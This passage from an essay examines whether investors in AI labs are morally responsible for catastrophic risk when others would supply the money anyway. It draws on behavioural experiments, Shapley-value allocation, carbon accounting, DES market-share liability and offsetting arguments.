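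Nefsky could reply that we are judging Small's willingness to take money for joining a killing, not the effect of his push. As with Kutz's picnic, Small might then be accountable without the push itself being wrong. Nefsky also thinks that refusing in order to avoid being accountable misses the point, since that reason concerns you and not the victim.

Budolfson changes the skin cream example so that buying the ordinary cream adds some harm, perhaps half of the average harm behind each purchase, while buying the murderous cream still adds none. He is inclined to think that the customer should still buy the ordinary cream, though he accepts that others may disagree. If he is right, the strength of our reasons isn't always proportional to expected benefits.

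His answer is harder to accept if staying out of a harm would deprive someone else of a great deal. The fund that would give its profit to a hospital may have some reason not to join the full round, but it is hard to believe this reason outweighs ten lives. If the fund's owners would have kept the profit, they have much less to weigh against that reason.

Nye and colleagues mainly ask what people should decide to do. They accept that when we judge responsibility afterwards, we may also care how much an act contributed to an outcome that would have happened without it. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that people are to blame for an outcome if their poor will towards it, such as not caring enough about it, was one of its causes. Suppose an investor joins the full round without caring about the danger, and the lab uses the money to buy chips that later contribute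 to a catastrophe. On Gunnemyr's account, the investor could be partly to blame for the catastrophe, even though refusing would not have prevented it.

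## Experiments on how people act when their part is not decisive

Economists have studied the replaceability excuse by offering people money to do something harmful and varying whether refusing would prevent the harm. These experiments mostly measure whether people use the excuse, which is different from whether they think it is a good one, because someone can take the money and still believe that taking it was wrong.

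*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives an example of someone who justified an act by saying others would do it anyway, and of someone who rejected that justification. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by telling members of parliament that less scrupulous Western countries would sell the arms if Britain stopped. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide the energy company Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

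### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues ran their main experiment in Bonn with 252 people, mostly students. In one condition, 124 people each chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a healthy young mouse. They had watched a video of mice being gassed, so they knew how the mouse would die if they took the money. In the other condition, 128 people chose simultaneously in groups of eight. Everyone who agreed to the killing got €10, but a single agreement was enough to kill all eight of the group's mice. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment.

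Among the people who chose alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. If the group setting made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Just under half of the mice died when people chose alone, and all of them died when people chose in groups.

The researchers also asked group members how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, which is the chance of being pivotal. People who gave lower answers took the money more often. Someone who cares only about the expected number of dead mice should find taking the money equally bad in both conditions if that chance is 1 in 8. At least half of the participants put it at 10% or less. The true chance was far lower, about 1 in 480 if each of the others refuses with probability 0.414, so taking the money killed roughly 0.017 mice in expectation.

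The paper estimates that only about 9% of these people would have killed eight mice for €10 if deciding alone. On average, they would have needed about €71, yet every group killed its mice. The forty worried investors in the earlier example could end up in the same position.

Of the participants who were certain that they weren't pivotal, 17.9% still turned down the €10. They may have been moved by something like the fair-share reply, although a few may have misunderstood the rules. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that group members who took the money may not have wanted to go home with nothing while others were paid, so the excuse of not being pivotal may not explain the whole gap.

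### One person after another

The same researchers repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. People deciding alone could keep €10 or send the charity €15, and 39.7% of 121 kept the money. In groups of eight, the charity would get €120 only if all eight people gave up their €10. Of the 120 people in these groups, 58.3% kept the money, and no group made a donation. When the researchers unexpectedly ran a second round, the share of people keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and hardly changed among those deciding alone.

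In a third version, 240 people decided in sequence, and each could see what the earlier members of their group had done. Of those who went first, 43.3% kept the money, about the same share as among people deciding alone. Once anyone in a group had kept it, the donation was lost, and only eight of the 153 people who decided after that gave up their €10.

A private funding round is somewhat similar to the experiment, because later investors often know that a lead investor has committed. The people who went first in the experiment could not say that somebody else had already caused the loss, and most of them gave up the money. But in the experiment's second round, after most of them had seen their group's donation fail, 76.7% of those who went first kept the money.

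People may claim that their part made no difference because it suits them, whether or not it is true. To test for this, the researchers asked 87 people with nothing at stake to estimate how likely a group member was to be pivotal. Their estimates were about as high as the participants', so there was no sign that participants had convinced themselves they were powerless. If anything, participants overestimated their influence. But they had only €10 to gain from a convenient belief, and an investor deciding whether a lab could replace $10 million has a much stronger motive to conclude that it could.

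### Replacement and social norms

In the mouse experiment, the mice died because other people had made their own choices, not because anyone took a refuser's place. Similarly, a funding round fills because other investors have already placed orders. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) studied replacement more directly in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, with experiments where a competitor might take a profitable deal that a conscientious person turned down.

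The 2017 version of their paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, reported that when no social norm classed a selfish act as immoral, people were more inclined to do it if somebody else otherwise would. They didn't use this excuse when there was such a norm. The 2023 version says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

The mouse experiment can fit the 2017 pattern even though many people would condemn killing an animal for €10. Nearly half of the participants did it when deciding alone, so they probably didn't share a clear norm against it. Going by Tallinn's account of other investors, people who fund AI labs don't share a clear norm against funding them either. If the 2017 pattern holds for these investors, they will readily use the excuse that the funding would have happened anyway, and public disapproval could make them less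 willing to use it even while the lab can still replace any one of them.

Danzer and Holzmann come closer to asking whether people think the excuse is good. In their preregistered experiment on consumption, people had weaker moral objections to selfish choices when the excuse was available. The excuse also affected how common they thought such choices were and how acceptable they thought other people found them. Believing that others will tolerate an act is different from judging it right, but it may be enough to make someone comfortable doing it.

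Holzmann (2026) tested whether people who may be unable to reduce a harm alone are more likely to support a rule that binds everyone. Some participants were told that another consumer could take up whatever consumption they gave up, and were then asked to vote on a carbon price. Being replaceable didn't increase their support for the price. Support fell by five percentage points if the revenue went into the general state budget, and didn't fall under the other two uses of the revenue. Total harm also rose, apparently because other consumers stepped in, and not because participants expected them to.

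Results in this field can have several explanations. In a well-known 2013 experiment, Falk and Szech reported that trading in a market made people less willing to save a mouse. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the experiment and got the same main effect, but extra conditions showed that repeated play caused it, not the market. The later group experiments are less open to this criticism, because people in groups took the money more often even when everyone decided only once.

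### Do investors pay to make a difference?

These people chose between money and a good cause, but none of them was buying shares. In *The moral preferences of investors*, Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025) asked 832 people online to bid for shares in invented companies that paid real dividends. Some companies gave 10 to 50 cents to a charity, some took 10 to 50 cents from money set aside for it, and some did neither. The researchers then drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid more bought the share at that price. Participants therefore had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the share was worth.

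For some participants, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not they bought the share. For the others, this happened only if they bought. Everyone had to pass a quiz on these rules before bidding, so they knew whether their own purchase was decisive.

Participants in the first condition bid 37 cents more for each additional dollar that went to the charity, although people who care only about consequences should pay nothing extra for a donation that will happen anyway. Harm seemed to matter to them even more. They bid 46 cents less for each dollar that a company took from the charity, although refusing to buy wouldn't have returned the money. Like Wei Dai, they seem to have disliked having a stake in such a company for reasons other than its funding. Most of them would presumably still have bought the harmful company at a low enough price, though.

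In the second condition, where buying made the difference, bids rose by 55 cents per dollar, 18 cents more than in the first. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and Bonnefon and colleagues report no evidence that investors care about their own impact. However, their data don't rule out a moderate effect. In a separate sample of 245 people with stakes five times as large, bids rose by 30 cents per dollar in the first condition and 56 cents in the second. Weighted by precision, the two gaps average about 20 cents, give or take 20. Education may matter too. Participants with a college education bid 33 cents more per dollar when the donation would happen anyway and 55 cents more when it depended on them, while the less educated bid almost the same in both conditions.

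These investors seem to have behaved quite differently from the people who kept €10 once a donation was lost. Part of the reason may be that following their conscience meant giving up less money. An investor in the main experiment who took 46 cents per dollar off a bid gave up at most 23 cents of value, whereas refusing the money in Bonn cost €10. Many people might pay a little to stay out of a harm they can't prevent, but far fewer might give up a large profit to do so. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation.

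### Ten times the impact

The expected-difference reply implies that an investment that adds 8 expected deaths should weigh ten times as much as one that adds 0.8. *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether investors think this way about carbon emissions.

Researchers recruited private investors from a Dutch shareholders' association and offered them a choice between two funds with the same past returns and risk. One fund had no climate benefit. The other saved either half a tonne or five tonnes of carbon dioxide for each €1,000 invested, depending on the investor's assigned group. The researchers then raised the fee on the preferred fund until the investor switched. They made real €1,000 investments for ten participants and paid for the promised carbon savings.

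The 97 investors who saw the smaller saving would pay an average of €42.49 extra for the sustainable fund. The 99 who saw a saving ten times as large would pay €48.78, and the difference was not statistically significant. Almost all of them could recall the correct figure afterwards. When the researchers varied past returns instead, investors paid more than nine times as much for an advantage ten times as large, which shows that the method could detect sensitivity to size.

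The result was the same among 118 experienced, wealthy investors who had shown a particular interest in doing good with their money. On average, they would pay €48.38 for the half-tonne fund and €49.64 for the five-tonne fund. The gap was a little wider when another group of private investors saw both funds side by side. They would pay €31.09 for the half-tonne fund and €40.07 for the five-tonne fund, which is 29% more for ten times the benefit. Investors also said that choosing the sustainable fund felt good, and about equally so whatever the size of the saving.

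If worried investors respond to expected deaths as these investors did to carbon, a better estimate of the replacement rate might hardly affect their decisions. They might pay something to avoid feeling uneasy about investing in a lab, whether the expected deaths from the investment were 80 or 0.8. A harm measured in lives might affect them more than one measured in tonnes of carbon, but these experiments did not test that.

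Private investors also tend to overestimate what their money does. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, found that the median private investor expected a €10,000 green investment to offset 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert said 2%, and the experts' most common answer was zero. Investors who say their money changes nothing at an AI lab are therefore making a less flattering claim than most green investors do, though it may be a more convenient one because it excuses a profit.

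### From ten euros to an AI lab

An investment in an AI lab differs from all these experiments in ways that could make refusal more or less likely. The possible profit is much larger, so an investor gives up more by refusing. The possible harm is also vastly larger and could include the investor's own death. Participants knew what would happen to the mice or the donation and when, whereas a catastrophe from AI is uncertain and might be years away. An investor can also take months to decide, ask for advice and talk to other investors, none of which the groups in Bonn could do. A fund manager who refuses gives up other people's profit as well as their own.

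The experiments therefore can't be used to estimate what fraction of investors in a lab would refuse if they thought their part was decisive. But they make it plausible that some investors take part only because they think refusing would be useless, and that others would want to stay out anyway.

Among the participants in Bonn who were certain that their refusal would save no mice, about 82% took the €10. According to the expected-difference reply, they did no harm that they could have prevented. Cullity might still compare them with the lookout and ask why they joined in. Whether the remaining 18% were principled or mistaken depends on which view is correct, and we can't settle that by comparing the sizes of the two groups or running a larger experiment.

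Behaviour matters to the factual premise that other investors would supply the money. In the mouse experiment, about 41% of group members refused. If the same share of investors refused to fund a new lab that needed every one of them, the lab would not get its money. But if a round attracted three times the bids it needed, and 41% of equally large bidders withdrew, the remaining bids would still total almost 1.8 times the target.

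## How large an investor's share would be, and what it would require

Anyone who accepts the fair-share reply still needs to know how large an investor's share is. Different ways of dividing 80,000 expected deaths among the investors in a round give very different answers.

Suppose a lab needs $9 billion for a project that carries 80,000 expected deaths, and won't start with less. It raises $10 billion from three funds, which pay $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion, and it leaves the spare billion in the bank. We could divide the deaths among the funds in proportion to their money, equally, or by the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Under that rule, each participant's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could join.

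| Fund's payment | Deaths by money | Deaths by head | Deaths by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 48,000 | 26,667 | 40,000 |
| $3 billion | 24,000 | 26,667 | 40,000 |
| $1 billion | 8,000 | 26,667 | 0 |

The project needs both of the larger funds, so the Shapley value gives them equal shares, although one paid twice as much as the other. The smallest fund gets zero because it never determines whether the project goes ahead, whatever order the funds join in. If the lab had used every dollar and every dollar had added the same danger, each fund's share would have been proportional to what it paid.

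If we divide the deaths equally among investors, each share depends on whom we count as an investor. If the smallest fund is a special purpose vehicle with 98 members and we count each member, the largest fund's share falls from 26,667 deaths to 800, even though no money has moved. Dividing by money invested avoids this problem, but it assigns the smallest fund a share of the deaths for a billion dollars that had no effect.

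### Four investors when two would do

To calculate a Shapley value, let *v*(*S*) be the harm if only the members of a group *S* take part. For each order of joining, let *P* be the group already present when a particular investor arrives. The investor then adds

*v*(*P* and the investor) − *v*(*P*),

and the investor's Shapley value is the average of this difference over all the orders.

Suppose four investors each bid $5 billion for a $10 billion round that goes ahead only if it fills. The lab scales each of them back to $2.5 billion. Any two could have filled the round, so if one withdrew, the lab would take more from the others. Each investor therefore makes no difference to the expected deaths, and their individual differences total zero, even though the round as a whole accounts for 80,000 expected deaths.

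Four investors can join in 24 orders. In every order, the first investor adds nothing, the second completes the round and adds all 80,000 deaths, and the last two add nothing. Each investor comes second in six of the 24 orders, so each has a Shapley value of a quarter of the total, or 20,000 deaths.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, applies the rule to a case from AI. Ten people separately copy and release GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and the first release does all the damage. None of the ten makes a difference, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage. Sempere recommends the rule partly because its values always add up to the total and equal participants get equal amounts. The Shapley value is the only formula that has both properties and meets two further conditions.

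To use the formula, we still have to decide who counts as a participant. If we add the lab's founders to the four investors and assume that nothing happens without them, an investor completes the group only by arriving third, after the founders and exactly one other investor. For each investor, this happens in 12 of the 120 possible orders, so each investor's value falls to a tenth of the total, or 8,000 deaths, and the founders get the remaining 48,000. If we also add a chipmaker that the lab can't do without, each investor's value falls to 4,000.

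More bidders also reduce each investor's Shapley value. If the founders are included and 20 investors each bid $5 billion, each investor's value is about 381 deaths, and all 20 together have less than a tenth of the total. Sempere finds the same pattern in hiring. If a charity has a job worth 100 units of good and one qualified applicant, each is credited with 50 units. With three applicants, the charity is credited with 75 and each applicant with about 8. Investors who say that others could replace them are therefore partly right under the Shapley value, because part of their responsibility shifts to the people nobody could replace.

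The shares also depend on how we group the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates people and a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 more. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of those if the state counts as one participant, but for only about 45,000 if the state counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. An investor could exploit this by splitting its bid between funds that count separately. If one of the four splits its $5 billion equally between two such funds, its combined share drops from 20,000 deaths to 16,000, and the share of each of the other three rises to 21,333.

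*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), which defines a person's responsibility as a Shapley value, warns that these values can be used to compare participants within one model, but not across models. An investor can therefore use the rule to compare their responsibility with that of the other investors, but not to determine whether they are responsible for 20,000 deaths or 4,000.

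More strangely, people who did nothing can get a share. Sempere supposes that a malaria charity spends $1 million on bed nets, and that Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them if the charity hadn't. The department spends nothing, yet its Shapley value is $250,000 of nets. By the same reasoning, if the lab had taken all its money from two of the four investors and turned the other two away, each of the four would still be responsible for 20,000 deaths. It is hard to believe that an investor whose bid was rejected is as responsible as one whose money bought $5 billion of chips.

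Sempere also argues that people who each pursue the highest Shapley value for their money will together do the most good. Parfit's trapped miners are a counterexample, since an unneeded fifth rescuer who followed this rule would also go to the platform. The Shapley value is more plausible as a way of assigning responsibility afterwards.

### Could the group have acted differently?

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first work out how much blame there is, then use the Shapley value to divide it. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. An earlier definition of blame, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), takes the others' behaviour as given,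 so each fisherman gets almost no blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern think that something has gone wrong if nobody is to blame for what the fishermen plainly did together. They measure the group's blame by how much the group could have reduced the chance of the harm, and lower that blame according to how difficult it would have been to coordinate. So there is little blame to divide if the fishermen have no common language, and a lot if they could easily have agreed on a limit.

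On this account, the number of investors in a round also matters. Four investors who each put in $2.5 billion could probably reach an agreement on one conference call. If agreeing would have been hard enough to excuse 30% of the group's blame, each would be responsible for 14,000 deaths instead of 20,000. Thousands of strangers who order shares through their brokers have no practical way to agree, so they would bear much less responsibility, even if they supplied the same $10 billion.

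### When a share equals the expected difference

In the round of a thousand tickets, an equal share and the expected difference under complete ignorance were both 80 deaths. Cullity relies on the same equality when he estimates the harm one person's carbon emissions do. If nobody's emissions are more likely than anyone else's to trigger a disaster, a person's expected harm is the total harm multiplied by that person's proportion of the emissions. The division by money is the same calculation with dollars in place of emissions.

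The four-investor round shows how the two figures separate. An investor there makes a difference only if exactly one of the other three bids.

| What the investor believes about the other three | Chance that exactly one bids | Expected difference, in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None, one, two or three will bid, all equally likely | 25% | 20,000 |
| Each is 50% likely to bid, independently | 37.5% | 30,000 |
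| Each is 90% likely to bid, independently | 2.7% | 2,160 |
| Each is 99% likely to bid, independently | 0.03% | 24 |
| All three will certainly bid | 0% | 0 |

If all four invest, an equal share is 20,000 deaths in every row. This matches the expected difference only in the first row, where the investor has no information about how many others will bid. A share based on money invested is in effect the expected difference for an investor who knows nothing about the others.

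Shares ensure that the whole danger counts against someone, though it may seem odd to hold investors to a figure that ignores what they know. If all four used that knowledge as an excuse, 80,000 expected deaths would count against nobody. The drawback is that an investor's share may be unrelated to what that investor can prevent.

### Carbon accounts

Banks and funds already calculate shares like these for greenhouse gases, and call them financed emissions. *The Global GHG Accounting and Reporting Standard Part A* (2025), from the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), sets out the method. Dutch financial institutions founded PCAF in 2015, and by December 2025 it counted more than 700 members managing nearly $100 trillion.

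The basic rule is that an investor's financed emissions equal

(the investor's outstanding stake ÷ the company's total equity and debt) × the company's emissions.

If a fund owns $10 million of a company with $1 billion of equity and debt, and the company emits 500,000 tonnes in a year, the fund reports 5,000 tonnes. The same rule applies to lenders and shareholders, so their portions add up to all the company's emissions. No investor can report less on the grounds that another investor would have bought the stake.

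An investor's share is their stake divided by the value of the whole company, which makes a large difference for a lab. Suppose the invented lab has no debt and is worth $100 billion after its $10 billion round. A new $10 million stake is one part in 10,000 of the company, so it is assigned eight of the round's 80,000 expected deaths, instead of the 80 it would be assigned as a share of the round alone. Existing shareholders are assigned nine-tenths of the total, although they put in no new money. Someone who bought $10 million of shares from an employee would also be assigned eight, although the lab received none of that money.

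PCAF also has each institution measure its stakes on a fixed date, such as the last day of its financial year. A fund that helped pay for a coal plant and sold its stake the day before would report nothing for it. This is tolerable for emissions, because the new owner reports them and will report next year's too. It works badly for the danger from a funding round, because a lab may spend the money within months, while any catastrophe might come years after the original investors have sold. A lab's investors would do better to set their shares of responsibility when they invest.

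### Paying by market share

Courts have had to divide responsibility for harm when nobody could say whose product caused it. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years neither she nor they could tell which one had made her mother's pills.

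In an older case, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man and one of them had hit him in the eye. The court made both liable unless one could prove his innocence. This only partly helped Sindell, because she had sued just a handful of the 200 makers, and perhaps none of them had supplied the pills. She also argued that the makers had acted together, but the court thought they had merely copied one another's methods, as companies often do.

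The Supreme Court of California adopted a new rule by four votes to three. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial part of the DES on the market, each would pay the percentage of her damages that matched its market share, unless it could show that it couldn't have made the pills. The court reasoned that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own products had done. The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay when it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury.

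The ruling supports the fair-share reply in one respect. According to Sindell's complaint, pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. If one maker had stopped selling DES, many of its customers would presumably have received another company's identical pills. The rule still makes each company pay in proportion to its share of the market, with no discount for sales a rival would have made.

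But in *Sindell*, market share is a way to estimate how many women each company injured. DES injured many women one at a time, so a company with a tenth of the market had probably injured about a tenth of them. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, and the lab would have mixed all its investors' money before spending it, so there would be no fact, even an unknown one, about whose money caused the harm.

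New York's rule fits the case of investors better. The trade publication Pink Sheet reports that under it a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy can't escape liability by proving that its pill didn't cause a particular injury, for example because its pills looked different. *Hymowitz v Eli Lilly and Co*, the New York decision, describes how courts in Wisconsin and Washington reasoned that every maker shared some culpability because each had added to the risk to the public. An investor in a lab likewise adds money to a dangerous project, whether or not anyone could trace that money to a particular chip.

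### What someone with a share may do

An investor who knows whether their share is 80 deaths or eight still needs to know what to do about it. Barry and Øverland's *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions* gives the most detailed account of what people owe for harm that would have happened anyway.

In Barry and Øverland's example, Robinson lives on an island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people each shovel a load of garden waste into the lake, and the water rises and drowns Robinson. Suppose 40 loads would have been enough. Barry and Øverland think Tom has a reason not to shovel, and its strength depends on how bad the outcome is and on the chance that his load will be part of what floods the island. That chance is 40 in 51, or about 78%. If 400 people were shovelling, it would be 10%, and the reason would be much weaker.

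On this account, much depends on how the lab allocates shares in a funding round. If it scales all four investors back equally, each is certain to supply part of the money it spends, but if it draws two names by lot, each has only a 50% chance of doing so. An investor whose bid the lab rejects has supplied nothing. Someone who buys existing shares after the lab has spent its money is like a man who shovels his waste in after Robinson has drowned, and Barry and Øverland see no reason for him to stop.

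They hold that Tom's reason is weaker than it would be if Robinson's life depended on him. He may throw in his waste if that is the only way to save another person from drowning, but not to help a neighbour tidy her garden. On this view, the fund that would give its profit to a hospital could join a full round, but an investor who wanted a second home could not.

Barry and Øverland also discuss a version of the case in which Tom shovels because he is digging up precious stones. They think that even if his load probably won't be part of the flood, he should share the proceeds with those he wronged or with their relatives. If his load turns out to be part of the flood, he has no claim to the stones and also owes compensation. When nobody can tell whose waste caused the harm, everyone who shovelled should normally split the cost equally.

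They add a case that counts against excusing Tom completely. Suppose a rescuer could save Robinson only by burdening other people. It seems fairer to burden the 51 than passers-by. If so, a government that needed money to guard against dangerous AI could more fairly tax the labs' investors than bakery owners, even if no single investor made a difference.

### Why investors would have to pay in advance

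The duty to compensate doesn't extend to a catastrophe. If AI killed everyone, there would be no victims or relatives to pay and no investors to pay them. If it killed a tenth of humanity, compensation of $10 million for each of 800 million deaths would come to $8,000 trillion, more than 5,000 times Anthropic's value when it listed, and the lab's shares would probably be worthless by then. The DES companies could pay because they and their customers still existed.

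So an investor who owes anything has to pay beforehand, while the harm is still only a risk. At $10 million a death, the 80 expected deaths from a $10 million investment come to $800 million, which no investor would pay for the right to own the shares. The sensible response to a danger that large is to refuse to invest, unless someone else would simply invest instead. If the danger were a thousand times smaller, the investor would owe $800,000, or 8% of the investment. Divided among the eight billion people at risk, that is a hundredth of a cent each. The investor could do more for them by spending the money on making AI less dangerous.

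### Offsetting a share

Some people offset their carbon emissions in this way, by paying to have an equal amount of carbon taken out of the air or kept out of it. Cullity estimates that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country can be expected to cause at least a quarter of a death and 290 cases of serious harm, such as a lost livelihood. Someone halfway through life could offset all their lifetime emissions for about $500 a year. He concludes that it is wrong for most well-off people not to offset theirs.

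He isn't sure that the expected harm alone makes investing wrong, because governments and many others share the responsibility. His firmer argument, about joining a worthwhile group effort, suits donations better than refusals to invest, because a grant that reduces the danger does so whatever the other investors do.

Suppose a donated dollar removes *k* times as much danger as an invested dollar would add if nobody replaced it. If an investor's share of responsibility is in full proportion to the money they put in, they can offset a stake *s* by donating *s*/*k*. If they are responsible only for the expected difference their money makes, and others would replace a fraction *r* of it, they can offset the stake by donating *s*(1 − *r*)/*k*. With a stake of $10 million, a *k* of 10 and a replacement rate of 0.99, the investor would owe $1 million under the fair-share reply and $10,000 under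 the expected-difference reply.

Nobody knows what *k* is. The danger from AI has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon, which does the same damage whoever emits it and which companies sell offsets for at $10 to $15. A grant meant to reduce the danger can also increase it, as critics say Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did. An investor who wants to be fairly sure of offsetting their share would therefore need to give well above the best estimate of the amount required.

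Cullity also leaves open whether emitting and then offsetting is as good as not emitting. If it is, then dumping your own waste and cleaning up someone else's can be as good as never dumping any. He mentions a further worry that offsetting, as a general practice, may help business continue as usual. Investors in labs should take this worry seriously, because a promise to donate the profits could make their implicit endorsement of a lab more persuasive to the people it wants to hire.

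### Investing and giving away the proceeds

Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety is a large-scale version of offsetting. If he is right that venture firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, his money added no danger and any grant that works is a net gain. If he still bears a share of the responsibility for the danger, his grants have to make up for that share.

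On paper, Tallinn could easily offset the danger his early investment added by giving away the returns. By Wei Dai's account, Anthropic's first round valued the company at $1 billion, and its listing valued it at about 1,500 times as much. New shares have diluted the early stakes, but a dollar invested in that round has probably become hundreds. If Tallinn gives those away, each needs to remove less than a hundredth of the danger that the original dollar added. Even that may be difficult, because a dollar that helps to start a lab could add far more danger than one that arrives when the lab is already rich.

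The policy also has the timing problem that Tallinn admitted, because Anthropic could use money invested in 2021 immediately, while the proceeds aren't available until the shares are sold. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes some of Tallinn's money, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, according to the critic who questioned him in 2025. Tallinn said that those figures left out about half of his giving, and agreed that a shortage of assets he could sell was limiting how much he gave. Anthropic's listing should make selling easier. He also agreed that it was uncertain whether the safety work he had supported made up for the extra competition between labs.

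Tallinn sees it as an advantage of the policy that his giving rises with his wealth. But that link also gives a donor a reason to wait for a higher share price and to dislike any law that would lower it. In a separate online discussion about AI shares, one participant mocked donors who would support a pause in AI development only once their holdings had risen another tenfold. As a partial remedy, Tallinn's critic suggested that investors publish any concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of working there could judge for themselves. Investors would lose very little by doing this, unless the company then refused their money.

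In 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated in an online discussion how investing and donating compares with abstaining, using Nvidia shares as the example.

1. Nvidia will probably spend $2 trillion on building up AI over the next couple of years, or perhaps $1 trillion if governments or companies pause AI development. A pause would therefore prevent $1 trillion of spending.
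2. METR has at least a 2.5% chance of contributing substantially to a pause. If its contribution is 10%, it prevents $2.5 billion of spending on average.
3. If another $50 million doubled that effect, each donated dollar would prevent $50 of spending.
4. If someone buys $5 billion of Nvidia shares and half of the money goes into AI, spending rises by $2.5 billion. A donation of $50 million, or 1% of the investment, would cancel this.

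Investing is then better than abstaining if Nvidia's shares return at least one percentage point more than the alternative and the investor donates the difference. The shares had beaten the American stock market by about 500% over the previous five years, so the employee concluded that investing and donating was more than a hundred times better than it needed to be. The employee made an exception for anyone with a specific moral rule against such investments.

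The person who had started the discussion replied that the estimate depended mostly on the guesses about METR, and that AI companies can buy influence too. If lobbying and publicity against a pause gave companies $20 of extra AI spending per dollar, an investor's money might do much more harm than the estimate allowed. If a twentieth of the invested money went on such lobbying, the $5 billion would add $7.5 billion of AI spending instead of $2.5 billion, and the investor would have to donate 3% instead of 1%. That alone doesn't overturn the conclusion, but if METR's effect were a hundred times smaller than the employee guessed, cancelling even $2.5 billion would take $5 billion, as much as the whole investment.

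The inference from past to future returns is even weaker. Someone who invests today can't donate gains from the last five years. If Nvidia's price already reflects what people expect of AI, its shares should on average do no better than others of similar risk, so the investor could buy those instead and donate just as much. In one respect, though, the estimate is too unfavorable to investing, because far less than half of the money spent on existing Nvidia shares is likely to reach AI.
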